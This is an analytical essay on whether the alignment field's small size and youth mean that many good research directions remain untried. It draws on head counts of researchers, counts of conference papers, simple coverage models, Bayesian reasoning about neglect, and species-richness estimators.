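# Field size and youth as predictors of how many good research directions remain unexplored

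## The argument that a small, young field leaves good ideas untried

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a small, new area that also includes policy work and protection against misuse. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand were by 2025.

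An alignment researcher with a new idea may search the literature, ask around, and find nobody working on it. Others may have considered the idea and found it poor, or nobody may have tried it yet. The researcher has to guess which, because trying the idea properly could take a year or more. People who lean towards the second explanation usually point out that the field has few researchers and that most of them joined recently.

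The first explanation borrows from the efficient market hypothesis in finance, which holds that prices already reflect what traders know, so an obvious bargain has usually gone by the time a newcomer sees it. In a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, Bai Li, a computational linguist at the University of Toronto, argued that similar reasoning applies to research. Researchers pick up solvable problems quickly because only the first to solve one can publish the result and get the credit. Li's example is BERT, a language model that beat the previous best scores on the standard tests of language processing in 2018. Researchers rushed to apply it, and by the middle of 2019 the straightforward applications had run out. Li's rule of thumb is that if an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years, then probably someone has tried it already or it has a flaw. An idea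 is more likely to be both untried and sound if the tools are only months old, or if the work needs resources or a combination of insights that hardly anyone else has.

The three-year rule can fail by decades, even in fields with plenty of people. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of computing with complicated probability distributions by random sampling, in the early 1950s. Bayesian statisticians badly needed such a method but didn't take it up until around 1990, even though one of their leading journals had published a generalisation of it in 1970. The people who knew the physics methods didn't know where the statisticians were stuck, and nobody seems to have considered the application and rejected it. Given this case, Li conceded that the rule fits incremental research better than groundbreaking ideas. Li also guessed that if almost any paper at the main computational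 linguistics conferences had not been written, someone else would have published something very similar within one or two years, but that guess is about a crowded field, where several people are close to every idea.

The three-year figure also depends on the size of the field, because obvious ideas are used up by work rather than by time. If 10,000 people working full time need three years to try the obvious uses of a new tool, 300 people would need a century to do the same amount of work. These numbers are only an illustration, and a smaller field may have fewer obvious ideas to try. But Li's rule comes from language processing, and it needs to be adjusted for field size before anyone uses it to discourage an alignment researcher.

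### The reply and its premises

The reply to the discouraging inference goes roughly like this:

1. Few people work on alignment.
2. They have not worked on it for long, so the total effort so far is small.
3. The number of directions they could try is large.
4. Therefore many good directions remain untried.

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people that had put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, made a version of this argument when it moved into alignment. It said that the space of plausible research directions was vast and that the field was probably still preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on a shared set of problems and methods. It inferred that they had explored only a small part of the space satisfactorily. The dominant approaches might be local maxima, better than similar approaches but worse than a very different one that nobody had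 tried. AE Studio therefore proposed trying many neglected approaches at once, and listed ten.

Hilton drew a milder conclusion from similar premises in a 2022 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours. Hilton thought progress looked hard but rated the problem moderately tractable, with a great deal of uncertainty, because there were many avenues for research and the field was very young. Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked in the field at the time, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. A later career review from 80,000 Hours said that promising new directions keep appearing because the field is so young.

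That last claim, from the career review, is that new directions keep appearing, whereas AE Studio describes existing directions that nobody has tested. New ones could keep appearing even if researchers tested every idea the month it appeared. A young field might well have both, but only the existing backlog helps to explain why nobody is working on an idea that people could have tried years ago.

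### What counts as a good direction left unexplored

A research direction is a line of work specific enough that a small team could find out in months, or a few years, whether it has promise. For example, one of AE Studio's ten proposals is to use signals from a person's brain as feedback when training an AI system. A team could build a small version and learn whether the feedback improves enough to justify collecting the signals. An agenda is a group of related directions with a common goal and method. AE Studio's plan to reverse-engineer how human brains produce empathy and cooperation is closer to an agenda. It includes a direction called self-other overlap, which means training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will then deceive people less. This direction has since been tested, and Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry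 in a catalogue of alignment agendas, lists a paper on it.

A direction is good if it would be worth the effort of competent people, even if it wouldn't solve alignment. It is unexplored if nobody has given it a fair test. An idea that someone sketched in two paragraphs on a forum years ago, and that nobody followed up, is still unexplored. Coverage is the share of the idea space (all the directions people could try with present knowledge and tools) that has had a fair test.

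Researchers may have considered and rejected many ideas even in a field where few have been tested. A good researcher can reject a bad idea in an afternoon, and hardly anyone publishes the ideas they drop that way. Ten people may have rejected a direction without leaving any trace that a newcomer could find. If this happens often, the lack of published work on an idea is stronger evidence against it than a count of completed tests would suggest. How much stronger depends on how good those quick judgements are, and there is less reason to trust them in a field without settled methods.

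### How well the premises hold up

Whether the field is small depends on how alignment is defined. *PSA*, a forum post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. It lists only the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably one newly announced group and some scattered individuals. It classes most other safety work, such as evaluating what models can do, as indirect. One researcher replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study how current models generalise or what goes on inside them.

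Anyone who counts only the researchers working on methods for superintelligence should also count only those methods as the idea space. The narrow count seems to help the argument because it includes fewer researchers, but it also includes fewer directions, so the ratio of researchers to directions may stay about the same.

Head counts of alignment researchers also miss relevant work done elsewhere. As 80,000 Hours points out, much relevant academic work carries no safety label, such as research on adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a model) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). This work is part of machine learning, which is neither small nor especially young. An idea that looks untried to alignment researchers may already have been fairly tested under another name, so a researcher who relies on the first two premises should at least search the machine learning literature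 before concluding that nobody has tried it.

Survey data provide some direct evidence that the field is young. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement from which many safety researchers come), about 40% of roughly 125 alignment researchers had been involved for two years or more, so most had joined more recently. Respondents also generally disagreed that current agendas cover the space of plausible approaches well.

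I would be easy to make too much of that second result.

AE Studio recruited its survey respondents through two forums, it has an interest in neglected approaches, and nobody, including the respondents, has seen the whole space of possible research directions. Respondents' answers about priorities are also a little awkward for the argument, because they thought the field was missing things but still preferred approaches that were already popular. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and least excited about theoretical work, the category where AE Studio thought its own neglected approaches would fall.

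The third premise is the weakest. AE Studio asserts that the space is vast, but the closest thing to a sample it offers is its list of ten. Four of the ten are not technical research directions: recruiting people into the field, encouraging safety businesses, scaling up AE Studio's consulting model, and approaching governments about policy and funding. The company says that another, building AI systems whose safety people can prove, is probably the least neglected of the ten.

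A vast number of untried directions does not show that many good ones remain, because anyone can generate endless variations on a bad idea. The argument also needs to assume, though its supporters rarely say so, that good directions are neither so rare that a small field could have found them all nor so easy to recognise that researchers took them first. The second condition depends on selection accuracy, which is how much more likely researchers are to work on a good direction than on a poor one.

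### Many good directions, or a good chance for one

The argument runs together two questions. How many good directions remain? And how likely is one particular unexplored direction to be good? A short calculation by AE Studio shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that $m$ neglected approaches remain, and that each has an independent probability $p$ of being crucial to solving alignment. The chance that at least one of them is crucial is

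$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If 100 independent approaches each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%. AE Studio takes this as a reason to pursue as many neglected approaches as possible, and it may be a good reason for a funder who can pay for a hundred teams. But a researcher who has time for only one approach has a 1% chance of success in both cases.

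The 63% figure also depends on the approaches succeeding or failing independently, which AE Studio says it assumed for simplicity. There might instead be an even chance that all hundred share a fatal mistake, such as relying on a property of today's models that stronger ones will lack, and a 2% chance for each approach if they don't. Each approach would still have a 1% chance on average, but the chance that at least one is crucial would drop to about 43%. Finding a crucial approach would also require testing them. If a fair test takes two researcher-years, testing all hundred would take 200. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on AE Studio's programme and similar efforts, and they would need more than 13 years.

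If coverage is low, nearly every direction is untried, good and poor alike, so finding that an idea is untried is almost no evidence of its quality. The finding should neither discourage nor encourage the researcher, who should give an idea that had a 1% chance before the literature search about a 1% chance after it. If researchers have covered much of the space and choose well, the same finding should lower the estimate a good deal.

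A specific reason for the neglect would be more informative than either general consideration. AE Studio suggests that its brain-based proposals were neglected because alignment researchers come mostly from mathematics and computer science and may seldom encounter current work in cognitive science. If this is right, it explains why nobody pursued the proposals, and their neglect is not evidence about their quality. Statisticians went without Markov chain Monte Carlo for decades for much the same reason.

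### Harder ideas and crowded topics

One objection to the reply is that ideas may get harder to find. If people solve the easier problems first, each new result takes more effort than the last. Some directions then stop being worth the effort, so fewer good ones remain than the number of untested directions would suggest. This could happen even in a small, young field, because a few hundred capable people could find the best ideas in a few years and leave a very large number of others that mostly aren't worth pursuing.

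The other objection is that researchers in a small field may crowd into the same areas. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a pessimistic essay, argues that most AI safety researchers choose problems because they are easy rather than because they are plausible bottlenecks to human survival. AE Studio now makes crowding a prominent part of its own case, complaining that talent and funding concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas.

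Crowding would leave more good directions unexplored, since 300 people on five topics test fewer directions than 300 people who spread out. It is still an objection because it changes the explanation. If researchers neglect good directions because of how they choose topics, then small size and youth don't explain the gaps, and a field ten times as large could have the same ones. Researchers might also be crowding where the good directions are. In that case, the directions they neglect will be worse than average, and a researcher whose idea no one else is pursuing should be less hopeful about it. The streetlight essay doesn't settle this, because its author mostly assumes the charge is true and expects many readers to disagree.

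## How many alignment researchers there are and when they arrived

The argument starts from the claims that the field has few people and that most of them are new. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) provides the count that later estimates start from. It lists about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each. The total in September 2025 was 604, excluding 25 people at three organisations that had closed. A second list, for policy, governance and advocacy, came to about 500. McAleese had put the two groups at 300 and 100 in 2022, so the technical group had doubled in three years. A curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year.

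### What the head count misses

McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. McAleese then checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess at its size. The largest guesses are 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR (which tests what AI models can do on their own) and 30 at Google DeepMind. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer.

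Some readers who knew particular groups thought the technical guesses were too low. One estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, while McAleese had guessed 10. The non-technical guesses could be too high. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that maybe a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on relevant topics.

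The Berkeley researcher also objected, more basically, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. The count leaves out academics who work almost entirely on AI safety but don't use the label, and a number of Chinese groups, including some that do use it. McAleese agreed about the academics, giving the example of a language model researcher who splits the week evenly between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods and wouldn't be counted at all. On the Chinese groups, McAleese said only that the list was an attempt to find as many organisations as possible, and asked for suggestions.

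McAleese's technical list could be missing many researchers in China. It has one group at a Chinese university, with ten people. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project that tracks published research, reports that 12% of safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023 had authors with Chinese affiliations. That figure leaves out articles published only in Chinese. It also uses a very broad definition of safety, so it doesn't translate into a number of missing alignment researchers.

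Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were higher than the old ones. The estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. If McAleese tends to find people only after they have worked in the field for years, the latest figure is probably too low. The reader suggested the undercount might be 50 to 100%, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200.

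Part of that revision comes from a change in method, though. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 version uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, so it lists DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese acknowledged that this makes the early figures too high.

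Not everyone on the technical list works on alignment, either. Of the 604 people, 26 work at organisations that McAleese classes under AI security or forecasting, and another 100 work at organisations that mainly evaluate models. Excluding them leaves about 480.

### Where "a few thousand" comes from

In February 2026, Qureshi estimated in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Qureshi started from McAleese's total of 1,100 technical and non-technical people, rather than a new count, and judged it too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same estimate for the same reason, and adds that not all of these people work on AI systems that might seek power, the area closest to alignment.

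So the estimate of "a few thousand" covers a wider field than alignment research. If 3,000 people split between technical and other work in the same proportions as on McAleese's lists, about 1,600 of them are technical researchers, and some of those work on security or misuse.

Including supporting roles can change the total more than several years of growth. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, gives about 400 people working directly on the problem, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, which agrees with McAleese's 300 for 2022. The same estimate adds another 800 people in complementary roles, a number it describes as highly uncertain. Someone could therefore have reported either 300 or 1,200 people in early 2023, depending on how large they wanted the field to appear.

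Author lists are another way to find researchers outside the safety organisations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, but only 1,233 of them had two or more papers in the collection. The larger number can't serve as a head count because it includes everyone who helped with even one paper.

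The count of 1,233 repeat authors is more useful for this argument, but it is also imprecise. It is too low in that it puts researchers with one pure safety paper and one that also deals with fairness into a separate mixed group, and the collection lacks the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. It is too high in that Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly and include people with only two papers in six years, which is far from a full-time job. The technical field is still small, and one or two thousand people, counting academics, seems a more likely size than either 600 or 3,000.

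### Papers at the main conferences

Accepted conference papers can be counted exactly, so they give a firmer record of growth than head counts do. A dataset released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to a class based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers misalignment and risks from the most capable models, while fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability have their own classes. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

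| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. A second count shows much the same pattern. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics, and found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

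The two counts aren't fully independent, since they cover three of the same conferences and both relied on DeepSeek models. Silva repeated part of the work with Google's Gemma. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics research, and on 85% about whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count. Errors of this size could change the yearly totals but couldn't produce a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

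However, the dataset covers only main-conference papers, and much alignment work appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. The gap is probably worst in the early years. Dozens of people already worked on AI safety full time in 2019, and nine papers can't be all they produced. So some of the apparent growth is older kinds of work reaching the main conferences for the first time.

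The labels have a similar problem, because the model assigned them from titles and abstracts alone, and the dataset's makers say the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy. An author who once described a paper as a study of robustness may now describe similar work as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and the labelling model may then count it as safety.

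From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers a year rose about fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical head count only doubled. Conference growth explains only part of the rise, since the conferences accepted just two and a half times as many papers. Most of the extra papers seem to come from people McAleese didn't count. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the dataset's makers could get, they linked only 150 to a safety organisation or funder on their list. This influx weakens the argument that many ideas remain untried, because it makes the field larger than McAleese's figures suggest, but it also strengthens the argument by making the field younger.

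The literature is orders of magnitude larger under a broader definition. ETO counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, across all kinds of publications. Silva counts 320 from 2020 to 2023, using a narrow definition and covering ten conferences.

### When the researchers arrived

People who make the argument often add that most alignment researchers arrived after 2020. McAleese's table gives some support for this. Of the 629 technical staff in it, including those at closed organisations, 495 (79%) are at organisations founded in 2020 or later, and 39% are at organisations founded in 2023 or later.

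But the table counts researchers by the year their organization was founded, which may not be the year they entered the field. METR appears under 2023, although it began earlier as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, so some of its staff were already in the field. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI before 2021. The table also dates some researchers too early, since a graduate who joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2025 counts under 2010. The table can't show which error is larger.

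AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It found nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, though 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. About 60% had spent less than two years in the field, so they must have arrived in 2022 or later, and the claim about 2020 holds easily for this sample.

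The survey doesn't quite measure when people arrived either. Respondents said how long they had been involved in the field, and some may have counted from joining a reading group, years before they did any research. Newcomers may also be more likely than busy senior staff to answer a survey request posted on a forum.

It is possible to check the survey against McAleese's growth rate. If the field grew by 21% a year and nobody left, then the people with at least two years' experience would be everyone who was there two years ago, or

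$$\frac{1}{1.21^2} \approx 68\%$$

of the present field. The survey found 40%. To get that figure without any departures, the field would have to grow by 58% a year. Alternatively, it could grow by 21% while about a quarter of its researchers left every year, or the survey could have reached too many newcomers. Probably all of these played some part.

High turnover would matter for the argument, because people who leave take their unpublished failures with them.

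Newcomers have kept arriving since the survey. A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, three or four times McAleese's technical head count. It isn't clear how many will stay. MATS, a selective fellowship programme, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but less prestigious programmes may well do worse. Even if only a quarter of the 2026 fellows stay, that would be 500 or more people in one year.

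### How much work this adds up to

The number of ideas a field could have tested depends on its total effort, for which the natural unit is the researcher-year: one person working full time for one year. Suppose a field has $N$ researchers now and has always grown by a fraction $g$ each year. Last year it had $N/(1+g)$ researchers, the year before it had $N/(1+g)^2$, and so on. The total effort is

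$$N+\frac{N}{1+g}+\frac{N}{(1+g)^2}+\cdots = N\,\frac{1+g}{g}$$

With McAleese's 604 people and 21% growth, the field's total work to date comes to $604 \times 1.21/0.21$, or about 3,500 researcher-years. At that growth rate, the field doubles every 3.6 years, so half of all its work was done in the last 3.6 years. That share doesn't depend on the headcount, so even a large undercount wouldn't change it as long as the growth rate was right.

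| Technical researchers now | Basis | Researcher-years so far |
|---:|---|---:|
| 604 | McAleese's count | 3,500 |
| 1,200 | McAleese's count, doubled for people it missed | 6,900 |
| 1,600 | Technical share of a field of 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 3,000 | "A few thousand", all of them technical | 17,300 |

The growth rate is the less reliable input. It comes from the version of McAleese's data in which every organisation has its present staff from the start, which overstates the early headcount and makes growth look slower than it was. Adding up the organisations in the table gives about 3,500 researcher-years if each had its present staff from the year it was founded, the same as the formula gives, but only about 1,900 if each began with one person and grew steadily. The total would fall between the two if organisations hired quickly and then levelled off.

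The faster a field grew to its current size, the less work it has accumulated. The doubling from 300 to 600 people between 2022 and 2025 implies growth of 26% a year rather than 21%, and at that rate the formula gives about 2,900 researcher-years. The true rate may be even higher, because the 2022 figure included about 80 independent researchers and others outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list has no general category for such people.

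The crowded field imagined earlier, with 10,000 people working for three years, would put in 30,000 researcher-years. Every row of the table gives a lower total for alignment research, and McAleese's own count gives about a ninth as much.

A newcomer also probably tests fewer ideas in a year than an experienced researcher, because newcomers spend part of their time learning the field. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. If half of the field's work comes from the last few years, much of it comes from people who were still learning how to choose a project, so the totals in the table probably overstate how many ideas have been tested competently. The totals also leave out work by AI agents.

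## How much of its idea space a field of a given size can cover

A few thousand researcher-years may be plenty for a field with 500 directions to test, and far too little for one with 50,000. A simple model shows how the answer depends on the number of directions. Every input is an assumption:

- The field has put in 3,600 researcher-years, close to the total that McAleese's head count gives.
- A fair test of one direction takes two researcher-years, and researchers do nothing but run such tests. The field has therefore run $n = 1{,}800$ of them.
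- The idea space holds $N$ directions, and $N$ doesn't change.
- Researchers choose each direction at random. Every direction is equally likely, and nobody looks at what others have done.

Any one test misses a given direction with probability $1-1/N$, so all $n$ tests miss it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/N}$$

This is also the expected share of the idea space that the field leaves unexplored. Ecologists use the same expression for the species that a sample misses, as Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) explain in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*.

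In a field with 1,000 directions, 1,800 tests leave about 165 of them (17%) untouched, while the same number of tests leaves 84% untouched if there are 10,000 directions. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates of the field's total work, from the lowest to the highest that the head counts allow.

| Researcher-years | Tests | Untouched if N = 1,000 | Untouched if N = 10,000 | Untouched if N = 100,000 |
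|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,900 | 950 | 39% | 91% | 99% |
| 3,600 | 1,800 | 17% | 84% | 98% |
| 9,200 | 4,600 | 1% | 63% | 96% |
| 17,300 | 8,650 | 0.02% | 42% | 92% |

Uncertainty about $N$ matters at least as much as uncertainty about the head count. Two people who agree on every figure for head count and growth will still disagree about coverage if one thinks there are 1,000 directions and the other thinks there are 100,000.

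The formula depends only on the ratio $n/N$, so the researcher time each test takes matters as much as the size of the field. If a fair test takes four researcher-years rather than two, the field has run 900 tests, and the untouched share of 1,000 directions rises from 17% to 41%. The same happens if researchers spend half their time following up earlier results, which is probably closer to the truth than assuming they spend none.

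Random choice wastes a lot of work when the space is small. With 1,000 directions, the 1,800 tests reach only 835 of them, and the other 965 tests are repeats. Researchers who coordinated perfectly could cover all 1,000 with 800 tests left over. But with 10,000 directions, even perfect coordination would cover only 18%, because there are too few tests.

### Crowding and habits of search

Real researchers crowd into popular directions. Suppose that 80% of the 1,800 tests go to the 100 most popular of 1,000 directions. Each popular direction gets about 14 tests, so almost certainly all of them are tested at least once. The remaining 360 tests fall on 900 directions, an average of 0.4 each, and leave $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, of them untouched. That is about 603 directions, compared with 165 if all the tests were spread at random. With the same crowding, the field would need about 7,600 tests, a little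 over four times as many, to get down to 165.

More generally, if a share $q_i$ of all tests goes to direction $i$, the expected number of untouched directions is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-nq_i}$$

The sum is smallest when every direction gets the same share, so any unevenness leaves more directions untouched than the simple formula suggests.

Crowding reduces coverage much less when the space is very large. With 10,000 directions, sending 80% of the tests to the most popular tenth raises the untouched share only from 84% to 89%. The two usual explanations for gaps in alignment research, that the field is small and that its researchers crowd, are therefore to some extent alternatives. Crowding adds little if the space is so large that a small field was bound to miss most of it. So if crowding causes most of the gaps, the space is probably small enough that a field of the present size could have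 covered it.

Researchers can also miss directions because of how they move from one idea to the next. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2019) simulated a science with only 14 candidate theories, one of which generated the data. Each theory was a linear equation relating some combination of three factors to an outcome. At each step, a scientist proposed a theory and compared it with the current consensus on new data, and whichever scored better became the consensus.

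Some of the simulated scientists, the mavericks, proposed any of the 14 theories at random. Others, the boundary testers, only added interactions between factors to the current consensus. Populations made up almost entirely of mavericks found the true theory quickly, while those made up almost entirely of boundary testers took a long time because they kept comparing overcomplicated theories with each other and seldom proposed the true one. The number of scientists did not cause this difference, because the model assumes an infinite supply of them.

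The remedy in the simulation was to let every scientist depart from habit with a small probability. All the populations in Devezer and colleagues' model then reached the true theory in about three to six steps on average, at least when the data had little noise. The simulated scientists had no memory of earlier tests and only 14 theories to search, so these speeds don't carry over to real fields. But the result shows that a field can run far more tests than it has directions and still leave the important one unexplored.

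### How much neglect counts against an idea

Coverage doesn't distinguish good directions from poor ones, but a researcher with an untried idea wants to know whether it is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 directions are good, so a random direction has a 10% chance of being good. If the field has worked on 200 directions and 60 of those are good, it has tried 60% of the good directions and about 16% of the poor ones. A good direction is therefore nearly four times as likely to have been tried as a poor one.

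The other 40 good directions are among the 800 untried ones. An untried direction now has a 5% chance of being good, half its chance at the start, so a newcomer would be right to take its neglect as a bad sign.

A field a tenth of that size, with the same selection accuracy, would have worked on 20 directions, 6 of them good. The 980 untried directions would include 94 good ones, so each would have a 9.6% chance of being good. The fact that this field hasn't tried an idea is therefore very little evidence against it.

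Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let $g$ be the share of good directions that the field has tried and $b$ the share of poor ones. Then

$$\text{odds that an untried direction is good} = \text{original odds} \times \frac{1-g}{1-b}$$

In the example, the original odds are 1 to 9. The larger field multiplies them by 0.40/0.84, which gives 1 to 19, or a probability of 5%. The smaller field multiplies them by 0.94/0.98, which hardly changes them.

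The multiplier is always at least $1-g$. If a field has tried 6% of the good directions ($g = 0.06$), its neglect of an idea can lower the odds that the idea is good by at most 6%, even if its researchers never try a bad one. Neglect by a smaller field is therefore weaker evidence against an idea.

This helps an alignment researcher only if the field is small relative to its idea space, and a field that has left 84% of the space untouched may not be small enough. If there are 10,000 directions, 1,800 random tests would reach about 1,650 of them, or 16%, which is close to the 20% that the larger field covers in the example. If a tenth of the 10,000 are good and researchers choose as accurately as in the example, they will have tried about half of the good ones. An untried direction would then have a 6% chance of being good, compared with 10% for all directions. With 100,000 directions, the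 chance would fall only to 9.6%.

Selection accuracy is therefore crucial. Researchers have measured it in genetics but not in alignment. If alignment researchers choose no better than chance, $g$ equals $b$ and neglect is no evidence about a direction's quality, whatever the size of the field.

The calculation also assumes that the newcomer knows only that an idea is untested. Usually it is possible to learn more. Suppose the researchers in the smaller field have taken a quick look at all 1,000 directions and found 200 promising, including 60 of the good ones, but have had time to test only 20, chosen at random from the 200. An untested direction still has a 9.6% chance of being good. But the 980 untested directions now fall into two very different groups:

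| Why the direction is untested | Directions | Good ones | Chance of being good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers looked at it and rejected it | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Researchers liked it but had no time | 180 | 54 | 30% |

Asking a few experienced people why nobody has tried an idea could move a newcomer's estimate from 9.6% to either 5% or 30%, which is more information about a single idea than any head count can provide.

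A small field could plausibly have looked at this many ideas. One per cent of 3,600 researcher-years is 36 years of work, or roughly 8,000 working days, enough for eight people to each spend a day on every one of 1,000 directions. But the example assumes, perhaps too generously, that a quick look is as accurate as the larger field's choice of projects.

### Estimating how many ideas nobody has tried

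All of this needs a value for $N$, which nobody has, partly because $N$ depends on how finely people divide the field. If they divide alignment into 17 broad topics, such as interpretability and evaluations, researchers have worked on all of them. But if they count every combination of method, model, data and training settings as a separate direction, there are millions, and researchers will never try most of them.

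Defining a direction as something a small team could test in months or a few years rules out both of these extremes, but it still allows very different counts. Splitting each of 1,000 directions into ten variants would raise the untouched share from 17% to 84%, even though the field had done the same research. If a test of one variant mostly settles the other nine, the 84% greatly exaggerates what the field has missed. The larger values of $N$ matter only if the directions differ enough that one can fail while similar ones succeed.

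Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. Some of their methods began in wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and I. J. Good needed to estimate the frequencies of code elements that were rare or absent in intercepted German messages (Chao and Colwell, 2017, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*). Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited Turing with much of it.

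As an invented example of how the methods would work for research, suppose someone sorts a field's past projects by idea and finds 600 projects on 300 different ideas. Researchers have tried 150 of the ideas once, 50 twice and the other 100 at least three times.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next project will be on a new idea is the number of ideas tried exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of projects:

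$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{150}{600}=25\%$$

If the projects came in random order, each of the 600 was equally likely to be the last. The last project was on a new idea only if no other project shares its idea, which is true of 150 of the 600. The next project should therefore also have about a one in four chance of being on a new idea.

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is for the total number of ideas. It also uses $f_2$, the number tried exactly twice. Suppose each rare idea attracts $\lambda$ projects on average and the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events. Then there should be $\lambda/2$ times as many ideas with two projects as with one, and $\lambda$ times as many with one project as with none. In the invented case, 50 is a third of 150, so $\lambda$ is two thirds. The number of untried ideas is then 150 divided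 by two thirds, or 225. In one formula:

$$300+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=300+\frac{150^2}{2\times 50}=525$$

So the field has tried at most 300 of 525 ideas, and at least 43% remain. The next project still has only a 25% chance of trying a new idea, because it is more likely to be on a popular idea, and researchers have already tried those.

The figure of 525 is a minimum because ideas that nobody has tried are probably less attractive than ideas that one team has tried. If so, their true $\lambda$ is below two thirds, and there must be more than 225 of them. Chao and Colwell show that the estimate is close to unbiased only when all the rare kinds are about equally easy to find. Schmitz and Rahmann compared estimators on simulated populations of 10,000 species and found that simple methods like this one tended to underestimate the total when some species were much rarer than others and the sample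 was small.

No comparable method gives a maximum. Efron and Thisted (1976) applied this kind of reasoning to Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words. They estimated that another body of work of the same length would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error of less than 150. But they could give only a lower bound, about 35,000, for the number of words Shakespeare knew but never used. Even a very large number of very rare words would barely show up in the known works, and the same is true of very unpopular research ideas.

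The estimators also assume a random sample, a fixed chance of finding each kind, and a finite number of kinds. Research violates these assumptions in several ways, some of which make the estimates too high and others too low.

Researchers read each other's papers. If they avoid an idea because someone else has published on it, more ideas will have exactly one project, and the estimates will be too high. If they rush to join anything that works, ideas will go quickly from one project to ten, and the estimates will probably be too low. The chance that an idea attracts a project also changes with the tools available. For example, hardly anybody would have studied jailbreaks before chatbots existed.

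Sorting projects into ideas can also introduce errors. Schmitz and Rahmann point out that in genetic data, sequences that appear only once are often reading errors, and analysts commonly remove them. The equivalent in research is an old idea under a new name. If 50 of the 150 ideas with a single project were renamed versions of well-studied ones, the field would have tried 250 ideas rather than 300. The minimum total would fall from 525 to 350, and the chance that the next project tries a new idea would fall from 25% to 17%. Much work relevant to alignment carries other labels, so this error could well be large.

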